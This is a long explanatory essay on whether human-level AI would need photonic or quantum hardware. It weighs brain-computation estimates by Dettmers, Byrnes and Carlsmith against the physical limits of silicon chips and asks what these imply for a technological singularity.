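# Would human-level AI need photonic or quantum hardware, and what would that mean for a technological singularity?

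## The question and the terms it needs

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which progress driven by artificial intelligence (AI) becomes so fast that people can neither foresee nor control its results. Most accounts begin with a machine that can do the cognitive work of a competent human. Most also assume that it will run on conventional chips, the digital silicon processors (mainly graphics processors) that companies now use to train and run AI models. Some researchers think these chips will be unable to do the job, or will do it badly, and look instead to machines that compute with quantum states or communicate with light.

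Their case, with the consequence that people draw from it, is a chain of five claims:

1. Human-level intelligence needs some resource X. Depending on the author, X is a huge rate of computation, direct communication among billions of parts, or a quantum effect.
2. Conventional chips cannot supply X.
3. Photonic or quantum machines can.
4. Those machines are decades away at the scale required.
5. So a singularity will come late, or unfold slowly, or never happen.

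Hardly anyone asserts all five claims together. In *The Brain vs Deep Learning Part I*, the deep-learning researcher Tim Dettmers (2015) came close to an all-silicon version of the argument. He estimated how much computing a brain does, compared that with the limits of supercomputers (memory, network links, electricity, the size of atoms), and concluded that a singularity this century was unlikely. In forum comments about five years later, he went further and said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for human-level AI, would be "physically impossible with classical computers". He saw quantum computing as the only real possibility, and if it failed he expected AGI never to arrive.

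The case for photonic hardware is milder. In *Optoelectronic Intelligence* (2020), Jeffrey Shainline of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology argued that hardware combining light with superconducting electronics has "unique potential" for general intelligence, but he did not argue that silicon must fail.

### Singularity, intelligence explosion and take-off

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of accelerating technology approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". The computer scientist and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) quoted this recollection in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, but argued that the essence of the singularity was the creation of intelligence greater than human, not rapid progress alone.

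The usual mechanism for a singularity comes from the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. That forecast failed, but the argument doesn't depend on the date. In a passage on organism.earth's page of quotations from him, Good accepts that computers might have a millionfold advantage over the brain in pulse speed, but still thinks it fairly probable that the machine would have to be "ultraparallel", running a great many operations at once.

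The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, treats this feedback loop as the core meaning of "singularity". He argues that a machine more intelligent than humans will be better than humans at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than any that humans could design. If humans designed the first machine, its successor will therefore be more intelligent than the first, and the same reasoning applies to the successor. He adds that this holds only if each machine does what it is capable of. Chalmers distinguishes the loop from a "speed explosion", in which machines think ever faster. The distinction matters here because a hard limit on chip speed would stop a speed explosion, but machines might still keep finding better designs and better software.

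Take-off speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Vinge allowed for a month or two, or even a day or two, while other writers expect it to take years or decades. Hardware affects this speed because AI that needs scarce new equipment cannot be copied as quickly as AI that can run on chips already in data centres. A surplus of such chips is called a hardware overhang.

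The worry about hardware is as old as the popular version of the singularity. Vinge thought it probably foolish to expect human-equivalent intelligence before computers matched the power of a brain. He described a 1992 workshop at which most participants expected computers to reach that power in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of it. Another suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, which could leave the computers of the day short by a factor of ten billion. If so, Vinge wrote, "we might never see a Singularity". His reason was that chips would grow too complicated for people to design, with no machines clever enough to take over the work, rather than that transistors would shrink to the size of atoms.

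### Counting computation

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers that may have a fractional part. The number of FLOP measures the size of a computing job, such as training a model. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures a machine's speed.

Neurons do not do floating-point arithmetic, so we cannot measure a brain's FLOP/s directly. We can only estimate how much arithmetic a computer would need to imitate neurons at a chosen level of detail, and more detail requires more arithmetic. Dettmers modelled each neuron as something like a small neural network and estimated about 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s. The fastest supercomputer of 2013 reached 0.58 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s on a test meant to resemble practical work, which is lower by a factor of about 1.7 million, or about 21 doublings. The size of that gap depends on the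 level of detail he chose, and his forecast also depends on how long each doubling is assumed to take.

### Photonic hardware is mostly not quantum

Photonic and quantum hardware, the two proposed replacements for silicon, are different technologies, though people often confuse them. Photonic hardware uses light to carry data, to compute, or both. A quantum computer stores information in quantum bits (qubits), which can be in a superposition of 0 and 1. Qubits can also become entangled, which means that their states can't be fully described one qubit at a time. Quantum algorithms make the possible outcomes interfere so that wrong answers tend to cancel. This enormously reduces the work needed for certain problems, but nobody knows of a large reduction for many others.

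Shainline's design, which he calls a superconducting optoelectronic network, shows how different the two can be. The network imitates a brain. When an artificial neuron fires, a superconducting amplifier drives a tiny silicon light source. The light spreads through channels on the chip to the neuron's many connections, where detectors register single photons. Each detection feeds a circuit of superconducting loops and Josephson junctions (weak links between superconductors that switch once the current passes a threshold), and these circuits do the computing. The network runs near 4 kelvin, about four degrees above absolute zero.

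Photonic hardware uses light to avoid a limit of electrical wiring. Shainline points out that a silicon device cannot practically drive current into thousands of others, so the devices share a switched network and wait for access to it. When many neurons fire together, the network becomes congested. Light from one source can reach thousands of receivers without queuing.

This scheme doesn't need superposition or entanglement to compute, because its signal is the presence or absence of a pulse. It is easy to confuse with quantum computing because some quantum computers also use superconducting circuits in a refrigerator, and others use photons as their qubits. In its press release on Shainline's article, AIP Publishing suggested that the same manufacturing techniques might one day help build quantum machines, or hybrids of the two. But any claim that one of these technologies is "decades away"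 has to be judged separately, because a better optical link between processors is almost no evidence about whether quantum computers will help AI, and a better qubit is no evidence for a brain-like optical machine.

### Where the chain can break

Each of the five claims could be false while the others are true.

Even if Dettmers counted the brain's operations correctly, a machine might reach human level with far fewer. He reports an analogy of the kind the AI researcher Yann LeCun uses, that bird flight is complicated in every detail, yet aircraft fly well on simpler principles. A commenter under the forum post *Comments on the singularity is nowhere near* made a related point, that Dettmers's analysis becomes much more reasonable if you replace "AGI" with "whole brain emulation", meaning a working copy of a brain in software. Copying a brain may take vastly more computation than matching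 its abilities.

Dettmers argued that evolution must have removed nearly all the waste from brains, because they use a lot of energy and animals carry about as many neurons as their diet can support. Dettmers therefore considered it arrogant to expect better algorithms from engineers who don't know how the brain learns. This is a fair warning against assuming easy shortcuts, but it doesn't establish a minimum. Evolution was saving calories, using cells, in an animal that also had to grow and repair itself, so we can infer little from it about the least arithmetic a chip needs to write a program or prove a theorem. Dettmers also complained that nobody can disprove the hope for better algorithms, only prove it by succeeding. That is true, and it makes the performance of AI systems on conventional chips the relevant evidence.

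The claim about silicon can fail even if the requirement is as high as Dettmers thinks, because engineers may be able to improve chips, memory and networks more than he expects. Much of the argument's force comes from silicon's limits, but even if silicon reaches those limits, its replacement may not help. Dettmers wrote that nobody yet knew what quantum AI algorithms would look like. He thought quantum computers would be useless for AI if the burden of correcting their errors grew too steeply, and that even a successful one might sit idle because nobody could feed it data fast enough.

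In Dettmers's favourable case, quantum computers would overtake conventional ones in the mid-2030s, much sooner than "decades from maturity" suggests today.

The conclusion is the least precise part, because late, slow and never are three different outcomes, and evidence for one need not support another. A commenter on *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen* argued that even that post's pessimistic physical limits would not rule a singularity out, since we know that about 3 megawatt-hours of energy can train an outstanding intelligence. A 20-watt brain uses that much in roughly seventeen years. This shows that physics permits intelligence that uses little energy, but not that anyone can manufacture it. Dettmers thinks people will never build a brain from proteins, or anything as dense from silicon. Vinge listed a route to a singularity that depends much less on computer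 hardware, the biological improvement of human intellect.

### Three things "need" can mean

Much of the disagreement hides in the word "need".

"Need" can mean that human-level intelligence is impossible in principle without new hardware, however many conventional chips one buys. That would be true only if the brain did something that no digital computer of any size could imitate. Vinge mentions Roger Penrose and John Searle as respected critics of machine minds, and Penrose has long argued that the mind depends on physics that no algorithm captures. Ordinary quantum computing in the brain would not be enough to make the claim true, because a conventional computer can simulate a quantum one, though the time required grows exponentially with the number of qubits. Experiments on quantum effects in neurons are relevant to the claim, but AI systems on conventional chips could test it more decisively,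 because a single system that did the full range of human cognitive work would refute it.

"Need" can also mean that silicon would work in principle, but nobody can build and pay for enough of it. The evidence for this is calculations about the brain, the physical limits of chips, and the cost and power demand of data centres. Dettmers belongs in this group even though he uses the word "impossible", because his obstacles are physical limits on computing and he says that, as far as he knows, the brain does not use quantum computing. The obstacles are heat, the size of atoms, memory that gets slower as it gets larger, and the speed of light, which caps the useful size of a cluster. They limit how much computing can be packed together, so they rule out human-level AI only if it needs more than that amount. He also wrote that his opinion had not changed since 2015, which is odd because his 2015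 essay predicted that conventional supercomputers would reach brain scale later this century if engineers overcame the obstacles and somebody paid.

The mildest meaning of "need" is that silicon can do the job but wastes energy or time. Most of Shainline's case is of this kind. Shainline (2021) wrote in *A Focused Research Organization for Superconducting Optoelectronic Intelligence* that digital hardware is poorly matched to the operations of synapses and so uses more energy, data and training time. Shainline (2026), in *Superconductors and Light Will Transform AI*, an article that also appears on a company's news page, again stresses high power consumption, along with tasks that are far harder for machines than for people, such as understanding continuous video. Laboratory measurements of energy and speed can test such claims. If they are right, new hardware would make AI cheaper, perhaps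 much cheaper, and a singularity on silicon would cost more but would not be ruled out.

### Two standards for human level

Authors also disagree about what the machine has to achieve. Dettmers sets a strict standard, under which an AGI makes no "silly" mistakes and responds reasonably to any problem, as a competent human would. Competent humans do make silly mistakes, so presumably he means the kind that no competent person would make. He then considers a looser standard, under which a system may make such mistakes as long as it solves problems better than humans on average. With that standard, and the same assumptions about chips and physics, he drops his objection and roughly agrees with another participant's forecasts.

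(Shainline uses neither standard. For him general intelligence is the ability to take in knowledge across categories and form a coherent picture of the world, which doesn't mention human performance at all.)

In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), Dettmers argued from "the physical reality of computation" that AGI will not happen. The next month, Dettmers told readers that AI agents should write more than 90% of code and text, and that people who don't use them will fall behind. The gap between the standards explains how Dettmers could hold both views, since a system can be that useful and still fail a test that allows no silly mistakes.

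A singularity may not require AI that meets the strict standard. Good's ultraintelligent machine surpasses people at everything, but his feedback loop needs only one ability, designing better machines. An AI system that sometimes made absurd mistakes could still sustain the loop if it did AI research well enough and something caught its errors. Dettmers allows for machines that are superior to humans in many respects, but he would not call them AGI because their abilities would be so unlike ours. If those abilities included AI research, an intelligence explosion could begin before anyone had built human-level AI in his sense.

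## Estimates of how much computation the brain performs

Dettmers's figure of about 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s is the product of seven numbers. Few of them are extreme, and the figure is large mostly because he chose to multiply them all together.

A neuron receives signals at junctions called synapses, most of which sit on its branching extensions, called dendrites. When the voltage in the cell body rises far enough, the neuron sends a pulse to the neurons it connects to. The simplest estimates count only these pulses. According to Dettmers, the futurist Ray Kurzweil's method multiplies the number of neurons by the number of synapses per neuron and by a firing rate of about 200 pulses a second. With 86 billion neurons and 10,000 synapses per neuron, that comes to 1.7 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s.

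Dettmers thought this left out most of the work. Neuroscientists had known for some years that dendrites produce electrical spikes of their own. In 2013 the few teams able to attach tiny clamps to single dendrites collected data showing that these spikes matter for information processing. In the visual system these spikes are sensitive to the orientation of an object. He therefore extended a standard model, the linear-nonlinear-Poisson cascade, in which a neuron filters its inputs, converts the result to a firing rate and then fires at random at about that rate. With dendritic spikes added, each neuron resembles a small convolutional network, a type of AI model that recognises images by passing filters over them. His formula is:

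8.6 × 10<sup>10</sup> × 200 × (10,000 × 5) × (5 × 50 × 5) ≈ 1.075 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s

| Factor | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 8.6 × 10<sup>10</sup> | neurons in the brain |
| 200 | updates per second, taken from the firing rate |
| 10,000 | synapses per neuron |
| 5 | recent time steps that still matter in the cell body |
| 5 | branches per dendrite |
| 50 | dendrites per neuron |
| 5 | recent time steps that still matter in the dendrites |

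Each neuron's input has 10,000 × 5 = 50,000 elements, and its filter has 5 × 50 × 5 = 1,250. Computing the convolution directly means multiplying every element of the input by every element of the filter, so each neuron needs 50,000 × 1,250 = 62.5 million operations per update. Including dendrites and time steps makes the total 6,250 times larger than it would be under Kurzweil's method.

Dettmers based the number of time steps on findings from psychology. People need about 80 to 200 milliseconds to recognise an object consciously and reliably, which is 2.4 to 6 frames of ordinary video, and Dettmers chose five steps. But each neuron in the formula updates 200 times a second, so five steps cover only 25 milliseconds. If the neurons updated at the video rate, the total would fall almost sevenfold. If they kept updating 200 times a second and the steps covered even 80 milliseconds, the total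 would rise about tenfold.

The averages are also rough. About 50 billion of the 86 billion neurons are granule cells in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, and these have about four dendrites and 15 incoming synapses each, far below the averages of 50 and 10,000. The cerebellum's 100 million Purkinje cells have around 100,000 synapses each. With Dettmers's separate dimensions for the two types, the estimate is 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s for the Purkinje cells and about 4.5 × 10<sup>16</sup> for the granule cells. The Purkinje cells, roughly a thousandth of the brain's neurons, would therefore account for nearly half of his total.

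Dettmers calls the result a lower bound because his model leaves out many features of the brain. It omits signals travelling back from the cell body into the dendrites and reflections in the axon, the neuron's output fibre, which he thinks might together almost double the total. It has no direct electrical synapses or glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells), and it ignores the shape of the dendritic tree. It also omits the proteins and genes that change how a neuron responds over minutes or hours, which he expects to add orders of magnitude. It does not include learning, because nobody knows how the brain learns. He had no reliable mathematics for much of what he left out.

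### Adding instead of multiplying

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, published a detailed reply in 2021. He explained that the product means doing at least one operation, each time a neuron updates, for every combination of a synapse, a dendritic branch, one of the synapse's five recent time steps and one of the branch's five. Most of these operations have no purpose, because each synapse sits on only one of the neuron's 250 branches. Byrnes saw no reason for a calculation to combine a synapse with a branch elsewhere on the cell.

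Instead, he would process each synapse once and then have each branch pass a summary of its activity towards the cell body. That takes about 10,000 + 250 steps rather than the formula's 10,000 × 250, which reduces the work by a factor of about 240.

He objected to the treatment of time too. A program doesn't need to revisit old inputs if it keeps a few running quantities, called state variables, that already reflect them. Suppose a neuron's voltage V fades by a constant fraction at each step while new input I arrives:

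V<sub>t</sub> = aV<sub>t−1</sub> + I<sub>t</sub>, with a between 0 and 1

V<sub>t</sub> expands to I<sub>t</sub> + aI<sub>t−1</sub> + a<sup>2</sup>I<sub>t−2</sub> + …, so one stored number includes all past inputs, with older ones counting less, and updating it takes one multiplication and one addition. A real neuron would need several such variables, but the factor of 25 for pairs of time steps mostly disappears. At any moment, most synapses have been silent for hundreds of milliseconds, and skipping them reduces the computation by perhaps another factor of ten.

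Together these changes make the figure roughly 50,000 times smaller. Byrnes asked readers not to treat the result as his own estimate, because he was only arguing against the 10<sup>21</sup> figure and had no model to propose. He also admitted that he had never simulated a neuron, and he answered the point about proteins and genes only with what he called intuitions. In a note added in December 2025, he wrote that he no longer endorsed many details of the post's first section, which discusses in general how much computation it takes to simulate brain algorithms. He stood by his analysis of the 10<sup>21</sup> figure and was more confident in it than ever.

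Some of these points had come up earlier in the comments on Dettmers's essay. A reader called Herbert asked why the formula multiplied synapses by branches when each synapse directly affects the voltage only where it sits. He thought that a single dendritic calculation per time step, for all inputs combined, would bring the total close to Kurzweil's. Dettmers replied that the formula multiplies them because that is how one counts the operations in a convolution. When Herbert pressed him, he agreed that this was a problem in his model, but he kept the convolution because he wanted to describe brains, deep learning and digital computers in the same terms, and he considered the approximation fair. That is a reason to use convolution as an analogy, but it doesn't justify calling the resulting count a lower bound.

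Other readers found smaller reductions. Takayuki Muranushi kept most of the formula but stored intermediate results so that some terms could be added rather than multiplied, and got 4.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s. Another reader pointed out that this shortcut works only for filters that can be split into separate steps. Witali Dunin-Barkowski objected to the firing rate. He wrote that granule cells fire about ten times a second on average and, with some 500 synapses each, need fewer than 10,000 operations a second, not the 10 billion implied by Dettmers's average. Dettmers accepted that he had made errors there.

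Estimates depend heavily on the level of detail being simulated. Takuya Matsuda reported in the same comments that researchers in Japan had run a billion-neuron model of a cat's cerebellum in real time on a supercomputer of about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s. At Dettmers's average computation per neuron, a billion neurons would need 1.25 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s, about 6,000 times as much. Dettmers replied that such models are too simple to reveal what the brain is doing. He may well be right, but he didn't show that his extra detail would let a model do anything that simpler ones can't.

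### Carlsmith's four methods

For a positive estimate, Byrnes deferred to Carlsmith's longer investigation, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith compared four ways of estimating how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform the brain's cognitive tasks. He did the work for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, and consulted more than 30 experts.

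He put most weight on what he calls the mechanistic method, which asks how much arithmetic it takes to model the brain's parts in enough detail to reproduce its performance. He found estimates of 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s plausible. A rough calculation gives a figure in that range. If 86 billion neurons have 10,000 synapses each and fire ten times a second, and each pulse reaching a synapse takes one operation, the total is 8.6 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s. With ten operations per pulse, it is 8.6 × 10<sup>16</sup>. Most of the disagreement is about how many operations to count for each pulse, and whether anything other than pulses matters.

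The functional method estimates the computation needed to replicate a part of the brain whose job artificial systems can already approximate, such as the retina or the visual cortex, and scales that up to the whole brain. Carlsmith trusted this method less than the mechanistic one because nobody is sure of everything the visual cortex does or how much computation it would take to replicate it, and the retina may be a poor guide to the rest of the brain. He took the visual-cortex estimates as weak evidence that his mechanistic range was not much too low. Estimates based on some neural-network models of retinal cells were higher, but he considered them even weaker evidence.

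One of the remaining methods uses the brain's energy supply to set an upper limit on its computation, and the other uses the rate at which the brain's parts exchange information. Carlsmith had not vetted the communication estimates and included them mainly to encourage further work.

Overall, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is enough, given the right software, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10<sup>21</sup> is needed. The minimum Dettmers gives is therefore close to the top of the range Carlsmith considers likely. In 2020 a V100, a graphics processor used for AI, delivered about 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s for around $10,000, so ten of them would have had a raw speed of about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s.

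A machine needs memory and communication as well as raw speed. Carlsmith assumed that both would always keep up with the arithmetic, but he warned that in practice they often don't. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the strengths of all its synapses, so the program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

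The range may be unreliable. Carlsmith, whose training is in philosophy, called the numbers back-of-the-envelope calculations and suspected that the experts who agreed to talk to him leaned towards low figures. Neuroscience offers few ways to check the numbers. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers had mapped its connections by 1986, yet when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017) tried standard neuroscience methods on a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor whose every signal they could record. They found interesting patterns but could not recover a meaningful account of how the chip processes information.

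Because the evidence is so limited, an expert's estimate depends a lot on their starting point. Some of the experts Carlsmith interviewed started with simple models that had worked and wanted evidence before adding detail, while others started with the full biology and wanted evidence before leaving anything out. Dettmers is closer to the second group, although even he left proteins and genes out of his numerical estimate.

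### What 20 watts can pay for

Physics provides a check that doesn't depend on how neurons are modeled. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information requires a minimum amount of energy. Erasing a bit puts it in a single state, whichever of its two values it held, and this lowers the entropy of the memory by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy cannot fall, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least that much. At absolute temperature T, each erased bit therefore releases at least kT ln 2 of heat.

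The human body runs at about 310 kelvin, and the brain uses about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second:

kT ln 2 = 1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 2.97 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules

20 ÷ (2.97 × 10<sup>−21</sup>) ≈ 6.7 × 10<sup>21</sup> erasures per second

A reader of Dettmers's essay, dirk bruere, did a rougher version of this calculation and got about 10<sup>22</sup> operations a second. He added that the brain probably performs several orders of magnitude fewer because of inefficiency.

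Dividing 6.7 × 10<sup>21</sup> by 1.075 × 10<sup>21</sup> gives only about six erased bits for each of Dettmers's operations. A computer that adds two 32-bit numbers and discards the originals turns 64 bits into 32, so it erases about 32. At 32 erased bits per addition, even a perfectly efficient brain could perform only 2.1 × 10<sup>20</sup> additions a second, a fifth of his estimate. With eight-bit numbers it could perform 8.4 × 10<sup>20</sup>, still below his estimate.

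Brains are unlikely to be anywhere near perfectly efficient. If a brain performed 1.075 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second on 20 watts, each operation would use about 1.9 × 10<sup>−20</sup> joules. Moving a single charged atom (an ion) across a neuron's membrane against a typical 70 millivolts takes 1.1 × 10<sup>−20</sup> joules, so each operation would have enough energy to move fewer than two ions. An ordinary signal at one synapse moves thousands.

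So the brain almost certainly does not literally perform 10<sup>21</sup> separate floating-point operations a second. The problem is worse if that figure is a lower bound, because another factor of ten from proteins and genes would require the brain to exceed Landauer's limit even if each operation erased only one bit.

Landauer's limit applies to erasing bits, not to computing as such, so a reversible computation, which keeps enough information to run backwards, can in principle use less energy than the limit. It is hard to see how warm, noisy neurons would manage this. Carlsmith didn't consider the energy argument conclusive, but he found arguments of this kind persuasive and thought the required FLOP/s were unlikely to exceed the bounds it suggests. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020*, notes from his exchanges with an AI researcher then at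 OpenAI, also covers whether the limit applies to brains. Conventional chips use far more energy per operation than Landauer's limit requires, so the argument doesn't show whether silicon can match the brain's energy efficiency.

### Why the cost of a simulation is not a minimum

None of this refutes 10<sup>21</sup> as the amount of computation needed to run Dettmers's model, since a model can need far more arithmetic than the thing it describes. A reader called Anton gave the example of transistors. Engineers have models of a single transistor that take a great deal of computation to run. Multiplying that amount by the number of transistors in a processor would give an enormous figure unrelated to what the processor can compute. Dettmers called this "quite right" and mentioned that one can often remove 90% of a trained neural network's parameters without losing anything. He still defended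 a rich model because a brain or a network may have to do a lot of useless processing before it finds anything useful. That is plausible for learning, but it doesn't tell us how much processing is necessary.

The same result can also take very different amounts of computation. Convolving two lists of 10,000 numbers directly takes about 100 million multiplications. The fast Fourier transform, a standard shortcut, gets the same answer in about 130,000 steps times a modest constant. If a circuit of neurons performs a convolution directly, a program that only has to produce the same output can use far less computation than one that copies the circuit.

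A copy of the whole brain would also include parts that may not matter for intelligence. Dettmers himself says the cerebellum does almost all of the brain's computation, while the cerebrum performs almost all of its important functions. Another commenter, Jayeson Lee-Steere, objected that a person needs neither a cerebellum nor both halves of the cortex to have human-level intelligence. If he is right, much of the 10<sup>21</sup> has little bearing on how much computation human-level AI needs.

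A successful brain simulation would show that a certain amount of computing is enough, but showing that conventional chips can't reach human level would require a proof that no program can succeed with less than some amount. Carlsmith says that none of his methods is a direct guide to the minimum, because the most efficient way to do a task need not resemble the brain's way or that of current AI systems. A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested that a lower bound might come from asking how fast a person could simulate a computer by hand, since a machine slower than that would have trouble outperforming someone who carried out its instructions. That bound is below one operation a second, which the commenter admitted is useless in practice. Between that bound and 10<sup>21</sup>, the brain estimates don't identify any point below which human-level intelligence becomes impossible.

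Optimists should also be cautious, because having enough FLOP/s to run a human-level system doesn't provide the software, and producing the software by training can take far more computation than running it. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that needs about 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP to classify one picture but took about 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP to train. His colleague Ajeya Cotra used the brain figures as one input to forecasts of when developers could afford to train human-level systems.

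Even if 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s is a real requirement, it is far from physically impossible. At the V100's speed and 2020 price, it would take about 11 million chips costing some $110 billion, before any spending on memory, networks or power stations. Dettmers would object that peak speeds overstate practical performance, since real work also involves moving data. That objection is fair, but it shifts the dispute from brains to how well engineers can connect, power and cool so many chips.

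## Physical limits of conventional chips

The H100, the Nvidia graphics processor that took the largest share of spending on AI chips in 2023 and 2024, has 80 billion transistors on a piece of silicon the size of a large postage stamp. It draws up to 700 watts and has a peak speed of about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. Carlsmith thought that speed was more likely than not enough for the brain's tasks. The limits of silicon therefore matter mainly if his figure is too low, or if something other than arithmetic speed limits the machine's performance. A company can get around some of these limits by adding more chips, but others get worse as the cluster grows.

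### Transistor size and heat

Transistors are still much larger than atoms. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) report in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that on a "3-nanometre" manufacturing process the gates, the parts that switch the current, sit about 48 nanometres apart. The industry's 2022 roadmap projects that this distance will shrink only to 38 nanometres by 2037, which would fit about 1.6 times as many transistors into the same area. Estimates of the narrowest possible gate range from 3 nanometres down to 0.5, roughly the width of one repeating unit of a silicon crystal. Manufacturing difficulty is already slowing progress, long before transistors reach atomic limits. The computer architect John Hennessy (2026) pointed out in his lecture slides *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* that the time between chip generations is growing. Transistor size limits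 how much fits on one chip, but people can still add computing power by buying more chips.

Heat limits a single chip more tightly than a cluster. For decades engineers lowered the voltage as they shrank transistors, so a square millimetre of silicon gave off about the same heat however many transistors it held. That stopped working when voltages became so low that transistors no longer switched off properly. Chips now run at roughly 0.7 volts. Ho and colleagues cite a theoretical minimum of 0.036 volts but consider it unrealistic, because a transistor that was on would then carry at most four times the current of one that was off. An H100 gives off up to 86 watts per square centimetre, more than ten times as much as a kitchen hotplate. Heat therefore restricts how fast a chip can run and how many layers of working circuitry engineers can stack. A cluster can spread the heat over a larger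 building, but this requires more cooling and longer wires.

Physical limits on chips sometimes apply to one transistor design rather than to silicon itself. In the early 2000s, the industry's roadmap predicted that current leaking through switched-off transistors would soon account for most of the power a processor used. Manufacturers then adopted the FinFET, a transistor whose gate wraps around a raised fin of silicon. Leakage from 80 billion transistors would waste about 520 watts at the rates of older designs, but about a hundredth of a watt at the rate reported for one FinFET.

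### Moving data between memory and processor

Fetching numbers takes much more energy than doing arithmetic on them. According to rough figures collected by Ho and colleagues, a 16-bit operation takes about 150 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10<sup>−15</sup> joules), sending one bit across a chip takes 600, and reading one bit from main memory takes about 5,000. Reading a 16-bit number from memory therefore uses more than 500 times the energy of one operation on it.

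Fetching also takes time. An H100 can do about 10<sup>15</sup> multiply-and-add steps a second on 8-bit numbers, but its memory delivers only 3.35 × 10<sup>12</sup> bytes a second. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculate that the chip must do about 299 of these steps for every byte it moves to avoid sitting idle. Multiplying two matrices meets that requirement if they have at least about 900 rows and columns, because the chip then uses each number it fetches many times.

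Writing a reply for one user uses the chip far less efficiently. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip reads the model's stored numbers and uses each about once. It does one step per byte rather than 299, so it would run at about 0.3% of its peak speed. Companies process many users' requests together to avoid this. Hennessy makes the general point that doing many things in parallel can hide the delay in reaching memory but can't make up for too little bandwidth.

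Memory thus limits the useful speed of one chip. Every chip added to a cluster adds memory bandwidth, so the limit mainly makes each answer more expensive than the chip's advertised speed would suggest.

### Signal delay across a cluster

An H100's clock ticks 1.83 billion times a second, and light travels 16 centimetres between ticks. Chips at opposite ends of a building therefore cannot coordinate at every tick, so they compute separately and exchange results periodically. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph asked how large a training run can become before these exchanges slow it down.

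A model learns in steps. In each step, it passes a batch of text through its layers in order, works backwards through them to calculate corrections, and then updates its parameters (the numbers it stores). Engineers can divide the batch, the layers, or the large matrices inside a layer among many chips. But each step must finish before the next can begin, and within a step most layers have to wait for the one before. As the cluster grows, each chip does less work between exchanges of data and spends more of its time waiting.

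"Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training" found that, in a three-month run on hardware like the H100, chips spend noticeably less of their time working once the run exceeds about 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP. That was about a hundred times the largest training run of 2024, and developers would have reached it in around three years at the growth rate of the time. Beyond that size, bandwidth limits performance, but adding chips still helps. If the share of time each chip spends working falls with the cube root of the number of chips, eight times as many chips do four times as much work. Better links between machines, of a kind Nvidia already offered, raise the threshold to around 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP.

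Near 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP, delay itself becomes an absolute limit, and we can reproduce the figure from their typical values:

1. A model with 100 blocks of layers needs about 400 matrix multiplications in sequence for each training step. At a minimum of 9 microseconds each, including communication, a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.
2. Three months then allow about 2.2 billion steps. With 4 million tokens per step, the model sees 8.8 × 10<sup>15</sup> tokens.
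3. A common rule for efficient training is 20 tokens per parameter, which gives 4.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> parameters.
4. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so the total is 2.3 × 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP.

Buying more chips doesn't change any of these numbers, but allowing more time raises the limit, which grows with the square of the time in this formula. A one-year run could therefore be sixteen times larger. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think faster connections might raise the limit by up to two orders of magnitude. Larger batches, or models with fewer and wider layers, might raise it further, though nobody knows how far either can go before learning suffers. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warn that their results are very sensitive to the inputs. More optimistic but speculative assumptions raise the point at which chips begin to sit idle by about three orders of magnitude.

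This limit applies to training one model on a cluster within a fixed time. It doesn't limit how many copies of the finished model can run, since separate copies needn't exchange data at every step. It is also very high. A brain working at 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second for thirty years would do about 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and even at Dettmers's 10<sup>21</sup> a second it would do about 10<sup>30</sup>. Nobody knows how to make a machine learn as much as a person from the same amount of computation, but the limit leaves room for a machine to learn less efficiently.

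### Defects

Dust and small errors ruin parts of every silicon wafer, and a larger chip is more likely to include a flaw. In the simplest model, flaws fall at random and the share of perfect chips is

Y = e<sup>−AD</sup>

where A is the chip's area and D the number of flaws per unit area. Suppose D is 0.1 per square centimetre, a round number for illustration. An H100-sized chip of 8.14 square centimetres would then come out perfect 44% of the time, and a chip a quarter of that size 82% of the time. A processor covering a whole 30-centimetre wafer would have about 70 flaws.

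Manufacturers deal with defects by including spare circuits and switching off the bad ones, which is how the company Cerebras can sell wafer-sized processors. They also join several small chips, called chiplets, in one package. Dettmers counts chiplets and better packaging among the few improvements still to come, because they raise the share of usable chips and lower the price. Defects make each unit of computing more expensive, but they don't limit how much computing a cluster can do.

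### How efficient silicon could become

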